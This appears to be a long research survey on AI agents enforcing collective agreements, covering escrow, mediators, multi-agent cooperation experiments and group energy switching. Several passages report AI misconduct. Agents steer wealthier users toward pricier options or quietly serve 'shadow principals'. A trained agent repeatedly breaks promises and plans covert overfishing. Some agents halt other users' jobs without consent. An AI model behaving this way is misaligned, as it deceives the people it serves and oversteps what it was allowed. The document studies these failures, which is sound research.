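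Many of the attacks that Sun and colleagues describe exploit the people and machines around the program. Whoever orders incoming transactions can read them first and insert their own just before, which traders call front-running, or just after. An attacker can also flood the network so that other people's commitments never arrive. If a campaign offers a refund bonus, someone who has already pledged could profit by delaying the final pledge until after the deadline. This would hardly be worth the trouble on Gita's street, but it might be for a campaign raising millions.

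Other schemes rely on a mediator to certify what program an agent is running. The mediator could take a bribe to lie, and no single participant would have the evidence to prove it. A mathematical proof that the program ran correctly would remove the need for trust, but in 2023 producing one made a model the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, run 10 to 20 times slower. Most systems relied instead on detecting and penalising cheating. This fails when the gain from cheating once far exceeds the penalty, and Sun and colleagues cite a $20 million loss from such an imbalance.

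For a street drain, ordinary escrow is simpler and probably safer. A smart contract makes more sense when the pledgers live in different countries or have no third party they all trust. Even then, the program can check by itself that the pledges have reached $400, but it relies on people to report whether the drain works.

### Checking that people kept their word

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) suggests judging a delegated task partly by how easily someone can check the result and whether anyone can undo it. Tasks that are easy to check need little trust, while irreversible ones need stricter limits on the agent. A payment into escrow is easy to check because the balance shows that it arrived, and it is reversible because the holder can send it back.

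Actions are harder to check, and it is harder still to check that someone has abstained. A household can show a landfill receipt for the rubbish it hauled, but the receipt doesn't prove that it never dumped a second load elsewhere. A boycotter can hide a purchase by paying cash. An applicant's agent could publish a log of every application it sent, but the applicant could still send another fifty by hand or through a second agent. Whoever receives the bids, applications or other effort is usually best placed to check. Freelancer.com can enforce its monthly limit on bids because every bid passes through its system.

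Deposits have to be larger when monitoring is poor. On the lake, a deposit just above 2 is enough only if inspectors catch every offence. If they catch a quarter of offences, the deposit has to be more than 8. If they also wrongly blame 5% of honest households, it has to exceed 10, because an honest household can now lose its deposit too. On average, an honest household then loses at least 0.5, which leaves it with at most 2.5, still much better than the 1 it gets when both dump. But if the gap between the chances of blaming the guilty and the innocent is small enough, the agreement is no longer worth signing.

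In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä doubts that complex AI systems could tell by inspecting one another whether they intend to keep their promises, and observes that nobody can predict a salamander's next move from a snapshot of its brain. Leskelä also considers a shared arbitrator, far more capable than the agents it assesses, which would judge whether they meant what they promised. Such a system would be expensive to run. In many of these cases its judgment also wouldn't be enough, because Gita can break a promise herself even if her agent is sincere.

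### When people disagree

Suppose the contractor digs the drain and the street floods anyway. The contractor blames a blocked culvert, and the households want their $400 back. A morning with a lawyer could cost more than that, and a contractor who expects nobody to sue has little reason to do the job properly.

Automated arbitration could make such a small claim worth pursuing. The parties would agree in advance to a standard clause that sends disputes to a neutral AI system. The system would review each side's evidence in private, investigate disputed facts, and instruct the escrow holder whom to pay. Either side could appeal to a person, and auditors would recheck a sample of decisions. If a hearing costs $1 instead of $500, the threat of losing a $50 deposit becomes credible.

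This should work best for narrow questions with good records, such as whether an applicant sent more than 20 applications. It would be riskier for the culvert. If the arbitrator and the contractor's agent use the same underlying model, they may make the same mistakes, and a contractor with hundreds of cases could learn which wording tends to win. The parties should therefore be able to see which model the arbitrator uses, and to reject it, before they sign.

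Some disputes will still need a court. An arbitrator's power comes from the parties' consent, so if Gita denies that she ever authorised her agent, she is also denying that she agreed to the arbitration. Such cases may be common. *Contracting by Agent*, by the American law firm FBT Gibbons, expects many contested purchases to be decided mainly on questions of identity and authority, often before anyone argues about whether the parties formed a contract. Courts are also needed to collect money that isn't in escrow and to refuse to enforce illegal agreements. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded in July that existing English law can largely handle cases where an AI system has caused harm, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026).

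Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on several of these problems together through *Scaling Trust*, a programme of nearly £50 million for tools and research to help agents coordinate securely on people's behalf. In the programme's thesis, Obadia (2026) imagines agents as "faithful representatives" that can cheaply find partners, negotiate and verify. In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro describes an early project to study whether AI agents that don't trust each other can design, negotiate and follow their own contracts.

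The programme's main test will be an arena in Britain where competing teams' agents run organisations in a small economy, trading, making payments and operating machines. ARIA planned to launch it in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to do so in early 2027. It could provide much better evidence than the financial attacks that Sun and colleagues describe, because machines and physical goods raise the checking problems that a ledger can't solve.

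### Whose side the agent is on

All these safeguards help to hold Gita to what her agent promised. They don't ensure that the agent promised what she wanted.

*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 AI models in about 325,000 runs. The 32 invented users were all named Alex but differed in finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each agent chose five options from a fixed list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes. The prices never changed and the requests gave no hint of wealth, so any consistent difference in the choices had to come from what the agent knew about its user.

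Eight of the models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every category with reliable results. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest effect, with a gap of $198 on flights and $284 a month on insurance between wealthy and poor users. GPT-5.5's gap on flights was $92. Much of the effect remained when the agents had no profile and could only read the user's emails. Blocking access to the user's financial information nearly eliminated the gap on flights.

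A richer traveller may want a better seat, so recommending pricier flights to wealthy users doesn't prove disloyalty. A price gap is harder to justify when the user asks for the cheapest flight. Even then, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, a gap of $208. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was only about $20. The models rarely mentioned weighing price against anything else. The users were synthetic and the agents only made recommendations, so the study doesn't show how much real people overpay.

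A price limit in dollars closed the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is partly because the limit excluded three-quarters of the options, which left little room for a gap. Gita still has good reason to write "$50" in her instructions instead of "a fair share". But the cap won't make her agent bargain, and the agent might spend the full $50 every time. She must also decide whether to share her bank records, which could help the agent work out what the drain is worth to her but could equally lead it to conclude that she can afford to overpay.

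Nobody had told the agents in that experiment to favour anyone else, but commercial agents may also serve other parties. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) discusses "shadow principals", such as developers, platforms and advertisers, whose interests an agent may quietly serve alongside its user's. Users often can't detect this because they don't see how the company trained the agent or what information the company chose to give it.

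Kapoor and colleagues expect the big platforms to control the first successful agents, because they already have the users, the data and the money. Such "platform agents" could monitor what people do and prevent actions that the platform doesn't want. The alternative is "agent advocates", which answer only to their users. Kapoor and colleagues argue that platforms keep their users divided and that organising against a platform takes too much effort, some of which an advocate could take on.

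A platform's agent would probably stay out of a campaign against its owner. Suppose a marketplace raises its fees and 10,000 sellers consider leaving together. An agent that belongs to the marketplace could undermine the campaign without refusing to join, either by failing to mention it or by telling each seller that too few others were likely to sign. In an assurance contract, a pessimistic forecast can be enough to make the campaign fail, and none of the sellers would know why it failed.

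Kapoor and colleagues call for publicly funded AI models, common technical standards and rules that stop platforms from shutting out other companies' agents. They concede that the makers of independent agents would face the same commercial temptations, and that agent advocates wouldn't by themselves solve collective action problems. In the meantime, researchers could adapt Priyanshu and colleagues' method to test for this kind of disloyalty. They would offer an agent two campaigns that differ only in their target, one against the company that owns the agent and one against a competitor, and compare how often it advised its user to join each.

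## Experiments with agents that sign contracts, use mediators or share a coordinator

Even if every agent were loyal and every pledge binding, someone would still have to propose a sensible agreement, and the other agents would have to recognise that it is sensible and sign it. In early tests of this, AI agents have done well in small games with known payoffs and much worse in tasks that resemble office work.

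### How a mediator works

A mediator is a third party that acts for everyone who delegates to it, following rules that are known in advance and can depend on who has delegated. For the two households on the lake, it could be a waste company with a public rule. If both households sign up, the company hauls their rubbish to the landfill, but if only one does, it dumps that household's rubbish in the water. Each household can now sign up, haul its own rubbish to the landfill or dump it in the water.

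| | Other delegates | Other hauls | Other dumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Haul** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Dump** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A household that delegates never does worse than one that dumps, and it gets 3 instead of 1 if its neighbour delegates too. Delegating also beats hauling, whatever the neighbour does. The company has no power over a household that stays out, and it fines nobody. The arrangement works because the company dumps a household's rubbish if the neighbour hasn't also delegated. Otherwise, a household could stay out and dump while the company hauled its neighbour's rubbish.

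Both households dumping is still an equilibrium, since a household whose neighbour dumps gets 1 whether it delegates or not. Promising a small payment would remove this equilibrium, much as a refund bonus does for an assurance contract. If the company promised 0.1 to any household that delegated alone, both would delegate and the company would never have to pay. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, give an example with two firms whose negotiating agents need a common format. Each firm prefers a different one, and each loses 2 if their formats don't match. A mediator can get them to use the same format by promising 8 to whichever firm uses the first format when the other doesn't. Both firms then choose the first format, and the mediator owes nothing.

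A contract changes the payoffs through payments between the players. Suppose both households agree that anyone who dumps while the other hauls must pay the other 3. Dumping on a neighbour who hauls now brings 2 instead of 5, and hauling beside a neighbour who dumps brings 3 instead of 0. Hauling is now better whatever the neighbour does. This works much like a deposit, except that the money goes to the injured neighbour.

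### Six models and four dilemmas

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested mediators and contracts on six AI models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5, and whoever names the lower price gains at the other's expense. Careful reasoning leads both players to name $2, although each would get $5 if both named $5.

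The researchers told every agent to maximise its own points. Each agent proposed a mediator or a contract, then voted for as many of the proposals as it liked. The agents then played under the winning proposal, but could still refuse to delegate to the mediator or accept the contract. In some other versions, the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time. In others, each agent met a new partner every round and saw a record of that partner's past behaviour.

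In the results, 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| | Average payoff | After better-scoring models displace the others |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including past partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

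Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. The models cooperated when they had one, and they mostly cited their own payoffs as the reason. This is encouraging for loyal agents because cooperation didn't depend on the agents being kind.

The last column comes from a simulation that starts with equal numbers of each model. Over 1,000 steps, the models that score well become more common. Something similar might happen if users kept switching to whichever agent earned them the most. Without a mechanism, this pressure drives out cooperative models such as GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in three of the four games. With a mediator or a contract, it drives out the models that use the mechanism badly. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best move but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

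Not every agent had to be good at drafting, because one good proposal was often enough. In most combinations of game and mechanism, at least one proposal won unanimous approval 70% to 90% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators would have made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games.

Contracts produced the most cooperation but divided the gains less evenly. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have received if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. With mediators, Claude and both versions of Gemini scored between 0.85 and 0.87. Claude's score under contracts is imprecise, but Tewolde and colleagues observe that Claude could be "overly nice". A user whose agent bargains poorly might therefore prefer a mediator, even if contracts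 create more value in total.

Reputation worked surprisingly badly. The models were less likely to cooperate with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record, and more information about past partners made the results slightly worse. Krier proposed both automated escrow and reputation systems to enforce small bargains between agents, and this evidence suggests that escrow would work better.

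The experiment has important limits. No game had more than three players. The researchers ran each match-up only three times, so the averages are much more reliable than the result for any single pairing. They also prove that mutual defection remains an equilibrium under all of these mechanisms, just as it does with the waste company. The most important limit is that the computer carried out every mediator's rule and every contract exactly as written, so nobody could dump in secret, dispute a bill or withdraw.

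### Choosing the agent is also a game

The simulation assumes that users pick whichever model earns them the most. Madmon and Tennenholtz point out that this choice is a game, because how well an agent does depends on which agents other people have. In their example, two firms bargain over a contract. Each can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second firm can add a tool that looks up market prices. Whatever the other does, each firm does best with the cheap model, and the second does best with the tool as well. Both end up with a payoff of 3.90, when expensive models and no tool would have given them 3.91 and 4.23.

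If a platform bans the tool, the firms still choose cheap models, but their total payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47. The first firm's payoff rises by 0.72 to 4.62, while the second's falls by 0.05 to 3.85. A loyal agent for the second firm would therefore vote against the ban, although a small payment from the first firm to the second would leave both better off. These payoffs are invented, but in practice a group could easily fail to agree on a rule that raises its total payoff if the winners can't pay the losers.

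### Promises that nobody enforces

*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) studied agents that could break their word, which *CoopEval* did not. Five agents fished a lake that held 100 tons of fish. After each month's fishing, the remaining stock doubled, up to a maximum of 100 tons. If each agent caught 10 tons, 50 would remain and the lake would refill. The agents chose their catches privately, then saw what everyone had taken and discussed it. Five copies of one Qwen model kept the lake productive for the full 12 months in every run.

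The researchers then replaced one of the five with a copy that they had trained on documents describing AI users as exploitative. None of the 15 groups lasted 12 months, and they survived 3.7 months on average. The replacement took an average of 23 tons in the first month. When the others objected, it often promised to take less, but it broke its promise in 82% of the months that followed one. In one run, it proposed in its private notes to catch 12 tons because the others might accept such a small excess as a mistake. When the replacement was instead a copy trained on documents about helpful users, 14 of 15 groups lasted the year, so introducing a different agent did not alone cause the disruption.

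Every agent saw every catch, but the only way to penalize another agent was to fish more. The experiment can't show how much enforcement would have helped, because the researchers trained the cheat to expect exploitation and didn't run a version with binding limits. The result also depends on the model. When the researchers repeated the test with a different model, OLMo, groups without a cheat collapsed about half the time.

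### One coordinator or many agents

In a matrix game, each agent knows who the players are, what they can do and what every outcome is worth. People who share a budget or a calendar rarely know all that. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, one for each user, with a coordinator, a single agent that serves all the users in a group, across 77 scenarios in four settings. These are the scores for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in a team could talk to each other.

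| Setting | What the score measures | Coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | Value of changes merged before the deadline, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Urgent patients booked in time, with the patients they displaced rebooked | 84% | 71% |

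In the fourth setting, a group ordered food together or booked a trip, and one person had a particular request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did.

Agents had the most trouble with the shared budget. Between four and sixteen researchers each asked an agent to run a queue of jobs overnight, and the budget never covered all the jobs. In one scenario, four people's jobs needed 288 million tokens, the units in which AI companies measure use, and the budget covered 100 million. If every agent starts all its jobs, the budget runs out before much is finished. Opus 5's agents reached 7% of the best possible result when they couldn't communicate. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than Opus 5 in every arrangement. Its coordinator reached 32% of the best possible result, its team 12%, and its team without communication 2%.

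Larger teams often did less. The share of Sonnet 5's agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. On average, fewer than two agents acted in a team of sixteen, compared with two or three in a team of four. For one of the GPT models, the share fell from 82% to 25%. Paliskara and colleagues found that the lower scores of large teams were associated with low participation, late starts and spending on unfinished jobs. They suggest that no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most.

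GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5's agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher. The score measures the value of all the finished work, so an agent can raise it by killing a colleague's unimportant job. It doesn't account for any objection the colleague may have.

### What a team lead could repair

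Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own that directs the others. Some leads had sole control over the jobs, and others could only give advice. Both kinds raised scores at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not.

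The comparison isn't quite fair to the coordinator. The lead had instructions to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to give everyone an equal share, while the coordinator's instructions ended "Do your best for everyone". Some of the lead's advantage probably came from being told what the researchers would reward.

The results from the software release support that reading. Four agents each needed to test and merge one change before a deadline, and the hardest scenario left time for only three. Opus 5's team scored 65% and its coordinator 79%. Adding a lead without further guidance reduced the team's score to 38%. When the researchers told the agents the release manager's order of priority instead of adding a lead, the team scored 97%.

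A lead didn't help with group orders either. The agent placing the order had usually been sent the special request but often hadn't read it. The request reached that agent before it placed the order in at least 94% of cases, but the agent had it in view when ordering in only 47% to 67%. Allowing only the lead to place the order turned 47% of Opus 5's failed attempts into successes, about the same as running them again. Stopping any agent from ordering until it had read its messages did so for 73%.

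At the clinic, letting agents message each other sometimes lowered their success. Opus 5's agents succeeded 81% of the time when they could only read the shared patient notes, and 70% when they could also send messages. When they failed a patient whose details had arrived over several calls, at least one of them had all the facts in 80% of cases, so lack of information wasn't usually the problem. The agents tended to offer the patient a later appointment rather than move a routine one. Clearer instructions, including a rule to book urgent patients the same day, raised the team's success from 70.5% to 95.3%.

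The experiment shows how much separate agents can lose through poor coordination, but it does not show that everyone should share a coordinator. A coordinator has to decide whose work to drop, and the person who loses out may want an agent that argues for them. The researchers also assigned the value of each job and wrote requests to match, so the coordinator could rely on what people said. Real users who knew that a coordinator ranked jobs by urgency would soon exaggerate how urgent their own were, and the experiment did not test how well a coordinator works when that happens.

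### Barter and the need for a common currency

A central agent can also be little help if the group lacks a suitable way to trade. In an experiment reported on a blog, Imas and Krishnan gave each agent one good and made it want a different one. Each agent could take one action per round and succeeded if it ended up with the good it wanted.

Two people can barter directly when each has what the other wants. If wants are random, the owner of the good you want has a one in two chance of wanting yours when there are three agents, but only a one in eleven chance when there are twelve. Most trades then need a chain of swaps, where some people temporarily accept things they can't use. In the experiment, two agents traded easily, but with 8 to 12 agents fewer than half of the trades succeeded.

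A central planner improved the results only slightly. Letting agents issue IOUs also helped little, and the agents never used the IOUs as money, even though they discussed money as the sensible solution. When Imas and Krishnan provided an exchange where agents could buy and sell for money, every agent got what it wanted. With eight agents, this took 23 messages in each direction.

The exchange worked without friction, prices stayed fixed in that run, and a blog experiment on this scale can't establish exact success rates. Still, the pattern is similar to the one in *Worse Together*. The agents could use a good procedure when somebody supplied it, but they didn't create their own.

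### People who program an agent in advance

The agents in the experiments so far made their own decisions. Researchers have also studied agents whose rules people set before a game starts and can't change afterwards. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), six people started with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, everyone put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pot. If the pot reached 120, they all kept whatever they had left; otherwise, there was a 90% chance that they would all lose it. Everyone could meet the target by giving 2 units a round and keeping 20.

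| | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| People playing for themselves | 8 of 12 |
| Agents that people chose from a list of five | 13 of 15 |
| Agents that people programmed | 7 of 8 |
| Three people and three agents | 11 of 16 |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation works as a commitment device. Someone who has already set an agent's rule can't give up in anger when another player free rides, or be tempted to hold back near the end. This is plausible, but the experiment had few groups. If delegation made no difference, the chosen agents would still come out at least this far ahead of the people about one time in five by chance.

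About 41% of the agents that people programmed compensated, giving more when the others gave less. Only about 10% reciprocated by giving more when the others did. Compensating makes sense if a shortfall would probably mean losing everything, but it is the opposite of a conditional commitment. Heitzig's matching procedure would reject such a rule, because the amount promised must never fall as others give more. A selfish player who knew that the other agents compensated could safely give nothing.

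*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which delegation made groups less successful in some conditions. The 460 participants played in groups of four. Each group had a target of 80 units and only a 50% risk of losing everything if they missed it. When people could choose from five amounts in each round, 91% of groups that played directly reached the target, compared with about half of those that used agents. With only three amounts to choose from, groups did about equally well with or without agents.

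The groups with agents were at least as generous, and their members gave something in more of the rounds, but their totals varied much more widely around the target. Such errors are serious when the threshold is 80 units, because a group that collects 78 runs the same risk as one that gave nothing, and a group that collects 100 has wasted 20. People who played directly could watch the total and adjust their contributions.

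The lower risk probably also mattered. With a 90% risk, someone in a group that gives nothing keeps 4 units on average, compared with 20 after paying a fair share. With a 50% risk, the average is 20 either way, so a group that failed may have preferred to gamble.

In a second, unannounced game, people who had delegated increased their contributions if their group had missed the target in the first. Among groups that played directly, those that had failed gave less in the second game than those that had succeeded, though only seven of these groups had failed.

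*Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) had made a theoretical case for delegation the year before. In its model, a person risks a mistake either once, when setting up an agent, or in every round, when playing without one. Delegation makes a population more likely to succeed if the chance of a mistake is below about 16% for people who program their own agents, or about 45% for people who use ready-made ones. The later experiment suggests that the model underestimates people's ability to notice and correct errors as they play.

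All of these delegates were simple programs with a few settings. An agent built on a language model could track the pot and, in the last round, add exactly what was missing, which would largely solve the precision problem. But if every agent can do that, each has a reason to wait for another to contribute. An agent that can't change its rule is less accurate but also less able to wait for others.

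### Whether people hand over control

Agents can help only if people use them. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), a preprint of the first experiment, reports that most people who had used an agent would rather play for themselves next time. In mixed groups that missed the target, 80% of the human players thought that people had given more than the agents, but the agents had given very slightly more.

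*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) examined the same reluctance in a trading game. The 243 participants, in 81 groups of three, took turns to propose swaps of coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different people. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. An adviser suggested a move, a coach commented on the player's own idea, and a delegate acted without asking. Players could ignore the help on any turn.

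In an earlier experiment, groups without AI achieved 53.7% of the largest possible gain. Access to a delegate raised this by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the adviser. The delegate's effect has a p-value of 0.03 before correction for testing three kinds of help and 0.10 after it, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The delegates also seem to have helped people who didn't use them. Players who made all their own offers in the delegate games gained about 22% more than players in the earlier experiment. This evidence is weaker (corrected p = 0.16), and the people who turned the delegate down may already have been better traders.

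Zhu and colleagues explain convincingly how such a benefit could arise. People trading on their own tend to propose cautious one-for-one chip swaps. The delegates proposed larger, less even trades that left both sides better off, and any player could accept them. The adviser used the same model, but players changed about three in ten of its offers before sending them.

Even so, 44% of participants said they would choose the adviser if they played again, while only 19% chose the delegate and 21% wanted no AI at all. The researchers hadn't told them how good the model was, so some of this reluctance may have been reasonable caution. Trading chips is also easier to agree on than paying for a drain, because nobody can benefit from a swap without taking part in it, so the experiment provides little evidence about free riding.

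### Why contracts succeed in games and teams fail at tasks

A contract solves an incentive problem. Incentives are the only problem in the prisoner's dilemma, because the rules identify the players, list their options and make everyone move. An agent that shares a budget with others first has to notice that the money is short, find out what the other jobs are worth, suggest a plan and act on it before morning. A contract doesn't help a team if fourteen of its sixteen agents never act.

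The remedies in *Worse Together* suggest that conflicting interests were not the main problem. Telling agents the order of priority, making them read their messages and giving them clearer booking rules all worked well, although none of these rewarded cooperation. If each agent had been determined to finish its own user's work first, a priority list would have changed little. But in the software release, the list brought Opus 5's team close to the best possible result.

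This readiness to give way makes the results harder to apply to loyal agents. If an agent steps aside as soon as it hears that its user's work ranks last, the group benefits, but the user may not have agreed to that. Some users would accept it as fair, but others would want something in return, and a more single-minded agent would insist on it. Better procedures may be enough for today's fairly accommodating agents, while more single-minded ones would also need contracts.

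Realistic tasks also allow far more agreements. A prisoner's dilemma has four outcomes, while one of the shared-budget scenarios had 92 jobs, which gives about 5 × 10²⁷ combinations of jobs to run. Weaker models had trouble with extra complexity even in small games. Tewolde and colleagues found that GPT-4o and the small Qwen model did not reliably settle on the better outcome of a stag hunt when they had contracts, but did with the other mechanisms. The stag hunt needs no payments, so the contract may just have given the models more to get wrong.

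Private information is also a difficulty. In *CoopEval*, every agent could see what each outcome was worth to everyone, so it could write a contract with exactly the right payments. The agents in *Worse Together* had to ask for this information, and they would have had a reason to exaggerate if they had been bargaining over compensation.

Nobody seems to have combined the two kinds of test by giving agents that serve different users a binding contract for a realistic task. The shared budget would be a good first test. Agents could propose ways to divide it, with payments from users whose jobs run to users whose jobs wait, and then vote on them, as agents did in *CoopEval*. Researchers could compare the results with those of a coordinator and a team lead, and report each user's result as well as the total. They could also let some users exaggerate, and let enforcement fail one time in ten.

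It also isn't known whether these results would hold in much larger groups. *CoopEval* tested contracts among at most three players, and the largest team in *Worse Together* had 52 agents, whereas a tenants' campaign or a limit on job applications might involve thousands. The experiments with refund bonuses used only human participants, so it isn't known whether AI agents would pledge early, wait until the last second or collect bonuses from hopeless projects.

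## Joint purchases and boycotts run through agents

Thousands of people already buy things together or boycott companies together, so there is evidence on both from outside the laboratory. In both cases, an AI agent would begin by finding other customers, collecting pledges that bind only if enough people join, and taking the result to a company. Once enough people have joined, those in a joint purchase want to go through with it, while those in a boycott may be better off quietly dropping out.

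### One dehumidifier, two campaigns

A shop sells a dehumidifier for $100, and each household that wants one values it at $110. A household that buys alone comes out $10 ahead. Suppose the agents of 1,000 households jointly offer to buy one machine per household if the shop cuts the price to $80. If the shop agrees, each household comes out $30 ahead.

Now suppose the shop's owner has been dumping waste in the lake, and the same households agree to buy nothing from the shop until the dumping stops. Each household gives up the $10 it would have gained from its purchase.

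| | The joint purchase is agreed | The boycott has begun |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the pledge** | +$30 | $0 |
| **Break it and buy alone at $100** | +$10 | +$10 |

The table leaves out the value of a cleaner lake, because one household's purchase makes almost no difference to whether the owner gives in. A household that breaks its pledge loses $20 in the joint purchase but gains $10 in the boycott. The shop can also prevent free riding on the joint purchase by giving the low price only to members, whereas nobody can exclude people who kept shopping from the benefits of a cleaner lake.

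The joint purchase also has to be worthwhile for the shop. If each machine costs the shop $60, it earns $40 on a sale at $100 and $20 on a sale at $80. Selling to all 1,000 households at $80 would earn it $20,000, the same as selling 500 machines at $100. It should therefore accept only if fewer than half of the households would otherwise have paid $100 there. If all of them would have, accepting the offer would reduce its profit by $20,000.

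A group gets a discount by bringing new customers, by saving the shop money on advertising or delivery, or by being ready to leave. If a rival sells the same machine for $85, the threat to leave is believable because each household would want to carry it out. If every shop charges $100, the group can only threaten to go without. The joint purchase then becomes a boycott, with the same $10 temptation to give in.

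### Switching energy supplier as a group

The best measurements of group buying through an intermediary come from Britain. In 2018 and 2019 Ofgem, the energy regulator, ran five randomised trials with customers who had been on their supplier's default tariff for at least three years. Default tariffs tend to cost more, and an average customer could save over £300 a year by switching, yet about half of British customers stayed on them. Ofgem (2019) attributes much of this to inertia and the expected hassle of switching.

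An auction among suppliers produced a tariff that other customers couldn't get. Unless a customer opted out, their existing supplier then passed their tariff and consumption data to energyhelpline, a price comparison service. Customers received three letters over about seven weeks showing how much they personally would save. To switch, they rang energyhelpline or went online and gave their name and postcode.

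| Trial | Letters with the exclusive tariff | Similar letters without it | No letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 27% switched | – | 3% |
| Second | 24% | 17.5% | 3.5% |
| Third | 29.5% | 24.5% | 4.5% |
| Tariff from a small or medium supplier | 19% | – | 4% |
| Second attempt, with people who hadn't switched in the first trial | 14% | – | 2% |

Customers who switched in the first trial saved an average of £299 each and £3.9 million in total (Ofgem, 2018). Ofgem later announced an average saving of £263 for the third trial. These figures are one-year projections based on past consumption.

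Most of the effect came from making it easy to switch, not from the group tariff. Letters without the tariff raised switching by 14 percentage points in the second trial and 20 in the third. Adding the tariff raised it by another 6.5 and 5 points. That further increase may not be due to a better price, because the exclusive tariff was usually not the cheapest available. About 70% of those who switched in the second and third trials took it anyway, which suggests many people were glad to have only one option to consider. An agent comparing prices would have been less likely to accept it, so group deals sold to agents would have to be better.

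Familiarity also mattered. In the first trial, 27% switched when their own supplier sent the letters, compared with 15% when Ofgem sent them. Only 26% of those who switched chose the exclusive tariff when it came from a small or medium supplier.

People who read early drafts of the letters found the term "collective switching" confusing, so Ofgem called the tariff an exclusive deal instead. A joint purchase can work among people who barely know they are in one, though it is hard to imagine a boycott working that way.

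The trials set no minimum number of participants, so suppliers had to bid without knowing how many customers they would win. In the second trial, about 63,000 eligible customers got letters offering the tariff and roughly 10,600 took it. If agents had collected binding pledges beforehand, suppliers could have bid for a known number of customers and would probably have offered a lower price.

Agents could also make the switch itself. Even with the letters, at least seven in ten customers didn't switch, and most of those who used energyhelpline preferred to do it by phone. An agent with permission to switch could do so without a call. No more than about 0.5% of customers in any of the trials opted out of sharing their data, but more might refuse to let an agent switch for them, because letting a company see your gas consumption is a much smaller step than letting it change your supplier.

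In the second trial, the supplier sent energyhelpline incorrect consumption data for most customers with one type of meter, 19,276 people in all. Ofgem excluded these customers from the results because their savings figures were wrong. Agents that bought automatically using the same data would have moved thousands of households to unsuitable tariffs before anybody noticed.

Customers also probably couldn't all save £299. Ofgem describes a two-tier market, in which suppliers attract active customers with cheap deals and charge inactive ones substantially more. If everyone had an agent that switched for them, suppliers would have no inactive customers to charge more, and the cheapest deals might well become more expensive. People who now never switch would still gain, but some of that gain would come from people who already do.

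### Shopping agents so far

*Agentic AI and consumers*, which the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published in March 2026, describes agents that watch prices, negotiate offers and switch providers for one person. The CMA expects agents to be most helpful to households with little time or confidence, since they now lose most from complicated markets. It also warns that agents might steer people towards more profitable products, or lock them in by making it hard to move their data elsewhere. The report discusses the risk of collusion among sellers' pricing systems, but not whether buyers' agents might pool their demand.

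The CMA's recommendations would still help group buying. It wants consumers to be able to move their data between companies, prove their identity securely and use agents across different platforms. Ofgem's trials relied on moving data between companies. Suppliers handed it over because Ofgem had the power to make them take part. A private organiser would have had to ask each household to find its old bills.

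Consumer Reports' *Building Consumer Agency* imagines a personal advocate for every consumer that would also spot patterns across many users and organise collective action. No established service yet seems to pool buyers through AI agents. The closest is *SwarmDeal Autonomous AI Group Buying Agent* (2026), a hackathon demonstration in which users describe what they want and an agent suggests a group purchase. It shows how the price would fall as more people joined, but its makers say only that it matches users "conceptually".

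Even Groupon, which made group discounts famous, has started with individual shopping. In October 2026 it opened a test marketplace for agents, with more than 50,000 activities across the United States. According to Lupa.cz's *Americký Groupon bude pod taktovkou Čechů prodávat přes AI agenty*, an agent can search, compare and fill a basket, but the user still has to pay. Groupon plans to let agents make payments in the future. Until then, an agent there can't make a binding pledge for its user.

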